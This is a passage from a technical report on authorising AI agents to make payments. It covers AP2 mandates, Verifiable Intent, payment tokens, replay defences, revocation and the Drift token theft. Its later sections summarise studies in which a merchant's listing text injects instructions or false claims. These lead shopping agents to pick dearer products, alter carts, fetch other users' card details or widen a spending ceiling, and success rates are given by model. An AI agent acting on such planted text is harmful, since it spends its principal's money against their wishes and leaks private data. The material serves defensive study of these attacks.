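The mandates and receipts together can serve as evidence in a dispute. An agent that receives a rejection receipt may use the open mandate again. A successful pair of receipts shows that the supplier accepted the order and that the payment went through, but not that the pumps arrived or that they work.

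### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a related format, Verifiable Intent, which Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced on 5 March 2026. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer. The first draft, which Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes, has up to three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
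|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | An exact purchase, or a set of limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for an exact purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment for the card network, and the final order for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

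If the user is present, the first two layers are enough, and the agent only passes them on. If the user is away, the agent adds the third layer and splits it in two, so that the network sees the payment and the merchant sees the order. Both halves contain a hash of the order, as in AP2.

The main addition is the first layer. AP2 lets platform A sign for the manager, but in Verifiable Intent the chain starts with the company that issued her payment credential, and her own device signs her instructions. This lets the card network trace the purchase to a known cardholder without trusting platform A. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. In practice the two overlap a good deal because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. The alliance now has both and is developing them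 together.

A longer-lived mandate gives a compromised agent more time to misuse it. The mandate in AP2's example of buying trainers expires after an hour, while the second layer of Verifiable Intent lasts at least a day when it sets limits. A month may suit an agent that waits for a price to fall, but one ready to buy pumps this afternoon doesn't need that long. Verifiable Intent also separates limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. If the manager specified the pumps only by description, the format would not require a verifier to reject the wrong kind.

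EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that the framework would give payment companies a shared service for registering and looking up what a consumer has authorised. This record would mainly help with instructions that cover several purchases.

### Payment tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

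The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the agent's platform sends the card details and a set of limits to the merchant's own payment processor. The processor returns a token that works only once, and the platform passes it to the merchant, which charges it like any other payment. For the pumps, the limits would look like this, in the format of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*:

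```
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 4000000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_123",
  "merchant_id": "pump-supplier",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T13:00:00Z"
}
```

The token protects the card well, because a thief who stole it could use it only to pay this supplier, for this checkout session, up to 40,000 dollars and before 1 p.m. The supplier keeps its usual processor and refund procedures, so adopting the protocol should take less work than adopting AP2.

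The token is weaker evidence of what the manager approved. The allowance includes the number of the checkout session, but no signature from her and no hash of the order. If the supplier replaced the pumps with a cheaper model during that session, the limits on the token wouldn't reveal the change. *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, by the processor Checkout.com, describes a version in which the platform authenticates its request with an HMAC. The platform and the processor share the secret key, so the HMAC can't prove to an outsider which of them made the request.

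Adyen, another processor, accepts only cards for these tokens, so a company that wanted to pay for pumps by bank transfer would need another method.

### What AP2 leaves to others

AP2 is meant to limit what an agent can do even if nobody trusts the agent, so it leaves identifying agents to the surrounding commerce protocol. Even with a valid mandate, a supplier still needs something like a signed web request to know whether platform A runs the purchasing agent.

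The specification also doesn't cover how the agent turns the manager's request into a draft mandate. If she asks for "the usual pumps" and the agent enters the product number of a wastewater model, the trusted surface will show her the wastewater model. She has to notice the mistake before she approves, because later checks compare the order only with the mandate.

According to AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 doesn't cover this. An open mandate works only with the key of the agent it names. If the purchasing agent handed the pump order to the procurement firm's negotiating agent, that agent couldn't sign the closed mandates with its own key. The purchasing agent could avoid this problem by letting the negotiating agent bargain and then signing the final order itself, but it would still need to check the terms. AP2 also doesn't specify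 how long companies should keep mandates or how someone handling a dispute would obtain them.

### Using AP2 for a payment between two companies

AP2 can express much of the pump order, including the product, the quantity, the supplier and the price. Kaushik lists business use among the aims of the FIDO work, and Fourez mentions agents that manage procurement for an organisation. But AP2 defines the user as the human who starts the task and provides financial authority, whereas the person who approves an order in a company is usually spending the company's money.

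A mandate can therefore show that the purchasing manager agreed to pay 40,000 dollars, but not that the manufacturer allows her to spend that much. It has no standard field for her employer, position or spending limit. GLEIF's proposed chain would provide this evidence, but there is no standard way yet to connect it to a mandate. Many companies also require a second person to approve a large payment. The manufacturer could run its own approval screen that waits for both people to approve before it signs, but a standard mandate wouldn't show the supplier that two people had agreed.

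The payment method is another obstacle. AP2's first version was built around cards, and its documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as future work. The specification does allow payments where the buyer's side sends the money and the supplier confirms its arrival. It also includes a payment date, which might suit an invoice due in 30 days.

For a bank transfer, however, the list of allowed payees contains only each supplier's identifier, name and sometimes its website. It doesn't include a bank account number, so AP2's checks wouldn't catch an altered invoice. The credential provider would need a reliable record of the supplier's account from another source.

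## Reuse, running totals and revocation

Suppose the purchasing manager signs a mandate for the 40,000-dollar pump order at noon, and the wallet company checks it at 12:20. At 12:25 someone submits an exact copy. The copy passes the signature check because the key, message and signature are the same. It would pass even if the manager had cancelled the purchase at 12:22. To refuse the payment in either case, the wallet company needs a current record of which mandates agents have used and which their principals have withdrawn.

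### Two sub-agents with 800 dollars each

Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 dollars in total on spare parts. It doesn't know which of its two sub-agents will find the better offer, so it gives each a limit of 800 dollars. Both grants satisfy the rule of attenuation because neither exceeds 1,000 dollars. One sub-agent then spends 800 dollars with a seal maker, and the other spends 800 dollars with a valve maker. Each seller checks the whole chain of grants and correctly finds that the purchase is within its limits, but the principal now owes 1,600 dollars in total.

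The two sellers could prevent this by consulting the same ledger. Let *R* be the remaining budget and *a* the price of a purchase. The ledger approves the purchase only if

*a* ≤ *R*, and then replaces *R* with *R* − *a*.

After the first purchase, *R* is 200 dollars, so the ledger refuses the second. The ledger has to check and update its record in a single step, as with the nonces in signed requests, or two simultaneous purchases could both pass.

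Each purchase now has to wait for the ledger. A lookup may take about a millisecond within one data centre and about a tenth of a second across an ocean. Neither delay matters for an 800-dollar order, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments. Availability is a bigger problem, because if the ledger goes offline, the sellers must either turn away honest buyers or accept purchases without knowing the total. Keeping copies on several servers helps only if the servers synchronise them before any server approves a purchase, which takes more time.

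The agent could instead give each of its two sub-agents a 500-dollar limit. Then neither could make an 800-dollar purchase, even if the other spent nothing. Somebody would still have to track each sub-agent's spending, because a sub-agent could otherwise spend the full 500 dollars at each of two sellers.

The payment account is often the simplest shared ledger. If both sub-agents pay from one prepaid card holding $1,000, the card issuer will refuse the second purchase. A company's main bank account doesn't offer this protection, because it usually holds far more than any one agent may spend.

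The ledger also needs rules about what counts as spending. The payment company Dakota reports separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole, and warns in its documentation that software that reads only the payee limits could exceed the overall one. In the example, a limit of 800 dollars per seller would not have prevented the overspending. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they are due, even before they go out.

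### Single-use mandates

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied how someone could reuse a valid AP2 mandate. The researchers, who work at eBay, describe four threats:

| Threat | In the pump order |
|---|---|
| Replay in the same context | The purchasing agent loses its connection and sends the same payment again |
| Replay in a different context | A thief redirects the mandate to another seller or task |
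| Misuse of leaked details | Someone who sees more of the mandate than necessary uses it for a payment nobody intended |
| Replay from monitoring data | Someone with access to platform A's debugging logs copies a mandate and submits it |

Reuse can happen without an attacker, because agents often retry when a reply is late and may run several attempts at once.

Lan and colleagues put a checking service between the agent and the seller. It first verifies the mandate's signature and age. It then computes a hash of the circumstances in which the mandate arrived,

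*h* = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope),

and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. If a thief has sent the mandate to another merchant, the hashes differ. Finally, the service looks up the mandate's nonce and records it in the same step. If the nonce is already on record, the service rejects the payment.

The researchers wrote the service in Python and sent it simulated agent traffic, with a mock merchant at the other end. They compared four versions:

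| Checks | Same payment sent twice | Payment redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also the nonce | Rejected | Accepted |
| Also the context hash | Accepted | Rejected |
| Also both | Rejected | Rejected |

The nonce alone doesn't prevent redirection, because a thief can submit the mandate to the wrong seller before anyone has used it. The full version stopped every attack and rejected no valid payments. These perfect scores follow from the design, since each version either includes a check or doesn't. The test mainly shows that the checks still work when many requests arrive at once. It doesn't show how often real payment companies omit them.

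At 10,000 payments a second, the full check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a separate breakdown, signature verification took 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce lookup 1.0 and the context hash 0.2. A payment company has to verify the signature anyway, so the added protection takes about 1.2 milliseconds. A nonce record serving several countries would be slower.

The record used about 12 megabytes at its peak. Lan and colleagues conclude that storage levels off, but their test lasted only ten seconds, so the record never held more than about 100,000 nonces. At the same 120 bytes per nonce, a service that handled 36 million payments an hour and kept each nonce for an hour would need about 4.3 gigabytes, which a company of that size could still afford.

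The service records the nonce before it forwards the payment. If the merchant's system then crashes, the pump payment won't go through, but a retry will look like a replay. The agent needs a way to check what happened to the first attempt, or the manager will have to approve a new mandate.

Single-use mandates also wouldn't have prevented the 1,600-dollar bill. Each sub-agent made one purchase with its own credential, so each nonce was new.

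### What AP2 version 0.2 changed

Version 0.2 of AP2 came out two months after Lan and colleagues' paper. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the new version, version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is away and defences against replay. The sample closed mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes its intended reader and a nonce as well as the hash of the order.

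A verifier still has to use these fields. FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, enforces the reader and nonce when it receives them. When a mandate has neither, FARIGATE records the checks as skipped.

A harder problem arises when an agent uses one open mandate for several orders. Suppose the manager approves four possible suppliers and a ceiling of 46,000 dollars, then leaves. At 12:20 the purchasing agent orders 200 pumps from one supplier for 40,000 dollars. At 12:25 it signs a new closed mandate and orders another 200 from a second supplier. The two closed mandates have different orders and nonces, so neither is a copy. Each is within the manager's limits, but the manufacturer now owes 80,000 dollars.

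AP2 forbids a shopping agent that has presented an open mandate from presenting another until it receives a signed rejection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model, responsible for following this rule. But AP2 treats that model as a potential attacker, and planted text that can make the agent order twice can also make it ignore the rule.

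AP2 does require developers to protect the receipts from tampering by the model. It allows credential providers, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens they have already issued, but doesn't require them to.

The verification steps in AP2's *Agent Authorization* don't include a general check for whether a mandate has been used before. After a successful purchase, the agent itself stores the receipt and narrows the open mandate, so the main record of earlier use is held by the agent being verified.

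Mandates for repeated payments are an exception. They can include a total budget. Before approving a payment, a verifier must add the requested amount to all earlier payments and compare the sum with that budget. After approving it, the verifier must update the total. AP2 doesn't specify a shared record of this total. If the manager allowed cards from two wallet companies, each company could keep a correct total of its own payments while the agent spent the budget twice.

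The pump mandate has no such budget, and its 46,000-dollar ceiling applies to each payment separately. The wallet company sees both payments, whereas each supplier sees only its own order, so the wallet company could allow only one successful payment per open mandate unless the manager had authorized more. Platform A could add a second safeguard by keeping the agent's signing key in ordinary software that planted text can't influence, and which won't sign another order until the previous one is rejected.

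Aviv and colleagues include replay among the 48 threats they list for AP2. On a ten-point scale, they score it 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents that use the same authority at once. Both scores are medium, just below the 7.0 cutoff for high. The formula averages a threat's general severity with how much it depends on features of AI agents, such as planning and tool use. Replay scores 8.9 for general severity but only 4.0 or 5.0 for dependence on those features, so the medium rating doesn't mean that the loss would be moderate. The researchers built attacks only for the eight threats they rated high, so their demonstrations don't cover the double pump order.

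### Reserving the money before paying

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a protocol that combines a running total with checks for withdrawn authority. They are executives at ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment products. For the pump order, the protocol would work like this:

1. The purchasing agent proposes the payment. It has no access to the bank account.
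2. The system looks up the manufacturer's current authority record, which lists who may approve what, up to which amount, and whether a second person must agree.
3. It checks that its information about withdrawn authority is recent enough.
4. It reserves 40,000 dollars of the available budget in a single step, so no other request can use the same money.
5. If the rules require human approval, the manager and any second approver confirm a hash of the exact payment, including the amount and the destination account. The system then repeats its checks.
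6. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
7. Software at the payment company recomputes the hash from the actual instruction, uses up the credential and sends the money.

The freshness test in step 3 compares the age of the saved status information with two limits:

current time − time of issue ≤ min(*L*ᵣ, *L*ₚ),

where *L*ᵣ depends on the risk of the payment and *L*ₚ is the organisation's own limit. If the limits are ten and five minutes, the system rejects information that is six minutes old and has to fetch a new copy. A small payment to a familiar supplier can rely on saved information. A large payment to a new supplier, such as the pump order, needs a live check.

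In ChainIT's example, two requests for 4,000 dollars arrive together when an agent has 5,000 dollars left for the month. The system reserves money for one and refuses the other. It would treat the two 800-dollar purchases the same way, as long as both sub-agents had to pay through it. If one sub-agent also had a company card that bypassed the system, the running total would be wrong.

If the connection is lost and the payment company doesn't reply, the protocol requires the system to treat the result as unknown and find out what happened before it sends anything again. When the system recognises a retry, it returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment.

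Blackburn and colleagues describe scenarios but report no evaluation, such as speed measurements, attack tests or trials with a bank. Existing bank and card systems generally don't accept ChainIT's credentials, so each would need an adapter. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol wouldn't help if an intruder took over ChainIT's signing systems, or if a fraudster persuaded the manager to approve a false invoice.

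### Withdrawing authority across companies

If the manager cancels the project at noon, she can remove the agent's access to the manufacturer's own systems at once. The supplier and the wallet company need to find out too. A company can tell them in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Delay after a cancellation at noon | If the issuer's server is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The agent must keep getting new credentials, and the issuer stops providing them | Up to the credential's remaining life, perhaps five minutes | The agent can work until its credential expires |
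| Status list | The verifier downloads a signed list of revoked credentials | Up to the permitted age of its saved copy, perhaps ten minutes | The verifier can use its copy until that becomes too old |
| Push notice | The issuer sends a message to each verifier | Seconds, if the message arrives | The verifier hears nothing and may keep accepting the credential |
| Live check | The verifier asks the issuer before each payment | Almost none | The payment has to wait |

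Short expiry works best between strangers, because the supplier doesn't have to contact the manufacturer. It is less suitable for an agent that waits a month for a price to fall, because the agent would have to keep getting new credentials, and attackers would have a reason to steal whatever lets it get them.

The World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List gives each credential a position in a row of ones and zeros, where a one can mean that the issuer has revoked the credential. A list for 131,072 credentials takes up only 16 kilobytes. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the supplier is checking.

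Push notices are fast, but the sender must know whom to notify. That is practical for the manufacturer's bank and a few regular suppliers. It is harder if in one afternoon the agent has shown its credential to forty pump sellers, some of which the manager has never heard of.

The methods can be combined. *Agent Identity Protocol*, an individual draft at the IETF separate from Prakash's protocol of the same name, generally uses short-lived credentials and adds a live revocation check for sensitive operations. Provable Authority makes a similar distinction based on risk. A live check seems well worth a short wait before a $40,000 payment to a new supplier. A café's agent that reorders cups could rely on a credential that expires in a few minutes.

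AP2 mostly relies on mandates expiring, and its verification steps don't mention revocation. If the manager cancels at 12:10 and the mandate expires at 1 p.m., she should ask platform A to disable the agent's key and the wallet company to block the payment. If the payment has already gone through, she will need a refund.

### The Drift theft

In August 2025, hackers used stolen access tokens to take data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Google's threat intelligence group investigated the thefts and reported them in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). According to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), the thefts ran from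 as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The hackers stole the tokens without having to trick the chat agent. According to Salesloft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing software, between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that customers had granted to Drift. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce had no reason to reject them as fakes.

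Short expiry would have given limited protection because the hackers also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Until someone revokes a refresh token, its holder may be able to keep renewing access for months.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the connections between their services on 20 August (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*), twelve days after the first known thefts. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the hackers had also obtained tokens for Drift Email, and told customers to treat every token that Drift held as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email tokens and disconnected Drift from Google Workspace, its office software (Lowenstein Sandler, *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*). Revoking the Salesforce tokens had not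 cut off access to the other services, so each connection had to be dealt with separately.

At least one company, the login system vendor Okta, avoided the damage without relying on revocation. Okta said its protections included restrictions on network addresses, according to TechTarget's *News brief Salesloft Drift breach update and timeline*. Under these restrictions, a service refuses even a valid token if the request comes from an unapproved address. Tokens tied to a private key offer similar protection unless the thief also gets the key. If Drift had kept the keys in the same cloud systems as the tokens, the hackers might have taken both.

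The pump supplier would face the same risk if platform A stored tokens for thousands of purchasing agents in one place. A thief who copied them could order from many suppliers at once, and each supplier would have to learn of the theft and block the tokens it had issued. The pump supplier could prepare by keeping a list of the tokens it has issued to each platform, so that it can revoke all of platform A's tokens together without first working out which ones were stolen.

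## When a properly authorised agent has been misled

Suppose the pump supplier lists two suitable models, one at 200 dollars and one at 230. The manager will accept either, up to 46,000 dollars in total. The listing contains a false claim that the cheaper model is out of production and that the more expensive one replaces it. The purchasing agent believes the claim and orders 200 of the more expensive pumps for 46,000 dollars. Its key is genuine, its access token covers orders, and the price is within the mandate. The order passes every check, and the manufacturer overpays by 6,000 dollars.

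A signature shows which key signed a message and what the message contained, but not why the agent chose this pump. The agent could attach its reasons, but it would only be repeating the false claim it had read. A stronger key or a longer chain of credentials wouldn't help either, because the agent does have the manager's permission.

This is a form of prompt injection, like the instructions that attackers hide in Agent Cards. The planted text can be a command, or a false statement that leads the agent to a bad decision.

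### The limits AP2 relies on

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it is designed to limit the damage a misled agent can do. According to AP2's security notes, planted text may still lead an agent to a bad product, but checks on the user's limits keep the worst loss "strictly bounded". For the pumps, those limits are the maximum price, the allowed payees and the acceptable products.

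The bound is only as good as the limits in the mandate and the checks on them. The supplier checks the product, and in this example it also wrote the false claim. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure what the user wants bring her back to confirm a purchase, but a merchant that has misled her agent has no reason to do so.

Faulty software can weaken the bound too. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a paper by the security researcher Yedidel Louck, lists 14 vulnerabilities in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. Louck confirmed one on a running server and the rest by analysing the code. He traces three of the flaws to the specification, which he says leaves limits on payees unenforced. But under AP2, verifiers are supposed to apply a payee list if the mandate contains one, so the gap is probably that the list is optional.

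### A first test with basketball shoes

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on AP2 with four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user was present and always asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with honest listings, the shopping agent ranked suitable shoes first. The researchers then added instructions to one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request.

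In another ten trials, the attacker was the user, who tried to talk the system into revealing someone else's data. The system revealed the data in two trials and made a partial attempt to do so in three more. The test shows that AP2's signatures don't prevent these failures, but it used only one shopping task and one model, so it can't show how common they are.

### Three attacks through a product listing

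Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test in which the user was honest and the merchant was not. They used the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0, with the sample agent that buys by card while the user is present. The merchant controlled the text of its listings and tried three attacks:

| Effect of the merchant's text | In the pump order | Model | Successful trials |
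|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches another user's payment details | The agent looks up the cards of another company on platform A | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| The agent builds a cart unlike the one shown | The cart gains a service plan, or the price per pump rises | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| The agent chooses a dearer product because of a factual claim | The agent picks the 230-dollar pump | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

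The first model is the sample code's default, and the second is its successor. In the first attack, the agent obtained a label for the other user's card, such as its brand and last four digits. This is a privacy breach, but a thief can't pay with the label. All 51 users in the test were fictional.

The researchers improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and the table shows the rates from the last round. In the first round, the first attack succeeded in 32% of trials and the second in 14%. A merchant who planted a first draft would probably succeed less often than the table suggests, but one who kept revising it could do about as well.

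The sample agent sets no limits in its mandates, which fits AP2's design for this kind of purchase because the user sees and approves the exact order. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would have spotted an extra item on the approval screen. For the third attack, the researchers scored the product the agent recommended, not a completed payment.

### How results varied between models

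Louck and colleagues repeated the third attack on seventeen Google models and two from other companies. The Google models chose the dearer product in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. These are some of the results:

| Model | Chose the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
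| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5 treated the merchant's claim as something to check. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar, more expensive brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product. This shows that a commercially available model can resist this attack, at least in the form tested.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Google's larger Pro models did worse than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Flash-Lite's successor did worst of all. The results apply only to the versions tested, so a supplier can't assume that a buyer's agent is safe because an earlier model from the same developer was.

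Training a model to ignore commands in product listings helps less against false statements, which contain no command to ignore. In a separate test, Louck and colleagues gave 27 models a factual claim that promoted a product, and the models acted on it in 71.8% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never did, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 3.1% of trials. An agent also can't distrust every claim that a product is out of stock, because many are true.

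How the text reached the model also mattered. When the researchers pasted a false claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The assistant seems to have had some protection against text in the chat, but shopping agents mostly read a merchant's text on its web pages.

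The problem also occurs outside AP2. The third attack succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent framework and 29 of 30 on another. With honest listings, neither framework's agent ever switched to the more expensive product.

### Checks on the lookup and the cart

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called AP2 Verified-Intent Protection, which checks what the agent does after reading a listing and makes little use of the listing's wording.

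The defence's first check covers the lookup of payment details. In the sample code, the agent gives the wallet company an email address and receives a list of that person's cards, so planted text can lead the agent to give someone else's address. Under the defence, the agent can give only its current session number. The wallet company identifies the user from that number, so planted text can no longer redirect the lookup to another user. The company then returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, and soon expires. A wallet company could also stop the leak by refusing any request for an account other than the one logged in, but that wouldn't tie the token to the cart.

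The second check compares the signed cart with what the merchant displayed. Software on the buyer's side saves each product's number, price and currency when the merchant shows its listing. Suppose line *i* of the cart has product *p*ᵢ, unit price *u*ᵢ and quantity *q*ᵢ, and the total is *T*. The software accepts the cart only if every pair (*p*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) appears in the saved listing, no quantity exceeds the user's request, and

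*T* = *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The check also requires the payee to be the merchant that displayed the goods. If the supplier showed pumps at 200 dollars each, a cart with 200 of them for 40,000 dollars passes. A cart with the same pumps at 215 dollars each fails, and so does one with a 1,500-dollar service plan that the supplier never showed. Taxes, delivery and discounts can pass as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user's request allowed them. Ordinary software should save the listing and check the cart against it, since a misled model could otherwise record a false listing.

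In the tests, these checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart. They raise no false alarms over wording, because they compare only product numbers, amounts and payees. But Louck and colleagues didn't try them on live shops, where the checks may refuse carts from some honest merchants who add a delivery charge late.

The same checks accepted all 68 carts from successful runs of the third attack, because each cart contained a product that the merchant had displayed, at the displayed price. Software can compare two prices, but it can't tell from the cart whether the cheaper pump has really gone out of production or whether the manager would prefer the more expensive one anyway, so somebody has to ask her.

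The defence therefore adds a rule about spending. If the user hasn't given a budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request, the software asks her to confirm. The rule would have flagged all 68 carts, but it also adds questions to honest purchases. In 24 cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, the software asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the eight with one.

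The defence also includes a scanner that looks for suspicious text, but Louck and colleagues treat it only as a backup. Language models that could see the scanner's verdicts and try again got 79% of the cart-altering instructions past it. The scanner also wrongly blocked 12% of 50 unusual but harmless texts.

Louck and colleagues reported the payment-details attack through Google's programme for reporting security flaws. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the sample code when the paper came out.

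### The pump order with and without a budget

Suppose the supplier also sells a third model at 300 dollars, and the manager's mandate doesn't name a product. The cheapest pump is right for the job, but the listing steers the agent to one of the others while she is away.

| The manager's instructions | Agent picks the 230-dollar pump | Agent picks the 300-dollar pump |
|---|---|---|
| No budget and no spending rule | Pays 46,000, a loss of 6,000 | Pays 60,000, a loss of 20,000 |
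| No budget, with the spending rule | Waits for her to confirm | Waits for her to confirm |
| Budget of 46,000 dollars | Pays 46,000, a loss of 6,000 | Refused |
| Budget of 40,000 dollars | Refused | Refused |

A budget stops the worst overcharge, but it also leads the software to treat any price up to that amount as acceptable to the manager. Under a 46,000-dollar budget, the 230-dollar pump goes through without a question. Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes needless questions without weakening the protection. That can't be right when a more expensive product still fits the budget. In another passage they have the user confirm such purchases, which would bring the questions back.

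A budget of exactly 40,000 dollars would prevent the loss but also block a legitimate order with a 500-dollar delivery charge. The manager allowed 230 dollars a pump because she didn't know the final price.

Louck and colleagues also applied AP2's own limits to the results of attacks on the 27 models. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the payment. A price ceiling equal to the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices, and a tight ceiling blocked all 567 switches to a more expensive product. But the price ceiling allowed all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. Limits on price and payee are therefore useful if somebody sets them tightly. The researchers haven't yet run the third attack against the AP2 sample agent that sets such limits.

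### When the seller's text raises the limit

A seller may also be able to influence the limit before the user signs it, as Aviv and colleagues demonstrated in their August 2026 analysis of AP2 version 0.2. In their example, a user asks for one camera at no more than 50 dollars, and her shopping agent drafts the mandate. The seller claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of headroom. Its pricing tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee, so the draft has an 80-dollar ceiling and lets the agent pay anyone. A second agent should flag both changes, but a recent edit to its instructions lets it accept them if the seller's explanation seems reasonable.

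The approval screen accurately shows the 80-dollar ceiling and labels it as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves it, and the seller charges 80 dollars for the camera. All later checks pass because they use the new ceiling. A 40,000-dollar limit for the pumps, raised in the same proportion, would become 64,000 dollars.

Aviv and colleagues would accept a seller's text as a source for a price but never as a reason for a higher limit. Ordinary software, not a language model, should control when the user is warned. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, indicate if the mandate has no payee list, and block signing for more than the user's own limit. That last check would require the manager to enter her limit somewhere the agent can't change it.

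The camera purchase is one of five demonstrations that together cover the eight of 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues rate as high in at least one of five AP2 setups. The simplest setup has one agent on each side. The others add separate tools for each side, several agents on each side, a marketplace between buyer and seller, or tools that both sides share.

| Demonstration | What it could mean for the pumps | High-rated threats |
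|---|---|---|
| A seller's text and tools widen the mandate | The manager approves a ceiling of 64,000 dollars | 3 |
| A merchant gives its tool nearly the same name as a shared one | A rival seller learns the order's details and uses them to call the wallet company's restricted tools | 2 |
| A wallet company doesn't keep its merchants' records apart | Another merchant obtains the token for the pump payment | 1 |
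| An attacker uses a lookalike address to force an older version of AP2 | The purchase loses its protection against replay | 1 |
| A fraudster's own agent supplies false risk information | A thief with the manufacturer's card number avoids an extra identity check | 1 |

No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so the researchers built their own and ran the attacks on it. The demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but not how many companies will build systems that allow them. The severity ratings are fairly consistent. Eight outside experts scored the factors behind the ratings for a sample of the threats, and the severity bands the researchers calculated from these scores matched the original ones in 111 of 120 cases.

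These weaknesses are harder to find in advance. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner that checks an AP2 system for them. In the marketplace and shared-tool setups, it detected planted text that shapes a mandate, but it missed such text in the setup with several agents on each side.

### Whether a bounded loss is enough

A defender of AP2 could reply that a bounded loss is acceptable for small purchases. Suppose a café's agent reorders cups that usually cost 60 dollars, with a spending limit of 70. If a false claim leads it to buy more expensive cups, the café loses at most 10 dollars and still gets cups. Asking the owner to confirm every order would defeat the purpose of having an agent. People also fall for false claims about stock, and shops and their customers accept those losses.

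This reply is convincing for the cups. Suppose a confirmation takes five minutes of someone's time, worth 5 dollars, and always exposes the trick. Let *a* be the share of sellers that try it, *p* the chance that the agent falls for it, and *L* the loss. Asking is worthwhile if

*a* × *p* × *L* > 5 dollars.

For *p*, take the highest and lowest rates from the test of the third attack:

| Chance that the agent falls for it | Cups (*L* = 10 dollars) | Pumps (*L* = 6,000 dollars) |
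|---|---|---|
| 73.3% | Ask if more than 68% of sellers try it | Ask if more than 0.11% try it |
| 1.2% | Never worth asking | Ask if more than 6.9% try it |

None of these studies measured how many sellers try this, but with the weaker model, asking about the pumps pays for itself if at least one seller in 880 does. The café can reasonably skip the question, but a seller whose listing misleads 10,000 cafés takes an extra 100,000 dollars, and few of the owners will bother to complain about losing 10 dollars.

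The ceiling on the pump purchase also limits only what the manufacturer pays and doesn't ensure that the pumps are useful. If the listing persuades the agent that a wastewater pump is safe for drinking water, the manufacturer may spend 40,000 dollars on pumps it can't use. The order won't trigger the spending rule if the wastewater pump costs the same as the right one.

The manager can avoid that mistake by putting the exact product number in the mandate and having software on her side check it before the agent signs. If the seller then tells the agent that this pump is no longer available, the agent should report that to her as the seller's claim, along with the price of every alternative. She can check with the pump's maker before she approves another model.

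## Who answers for a disputed transaction

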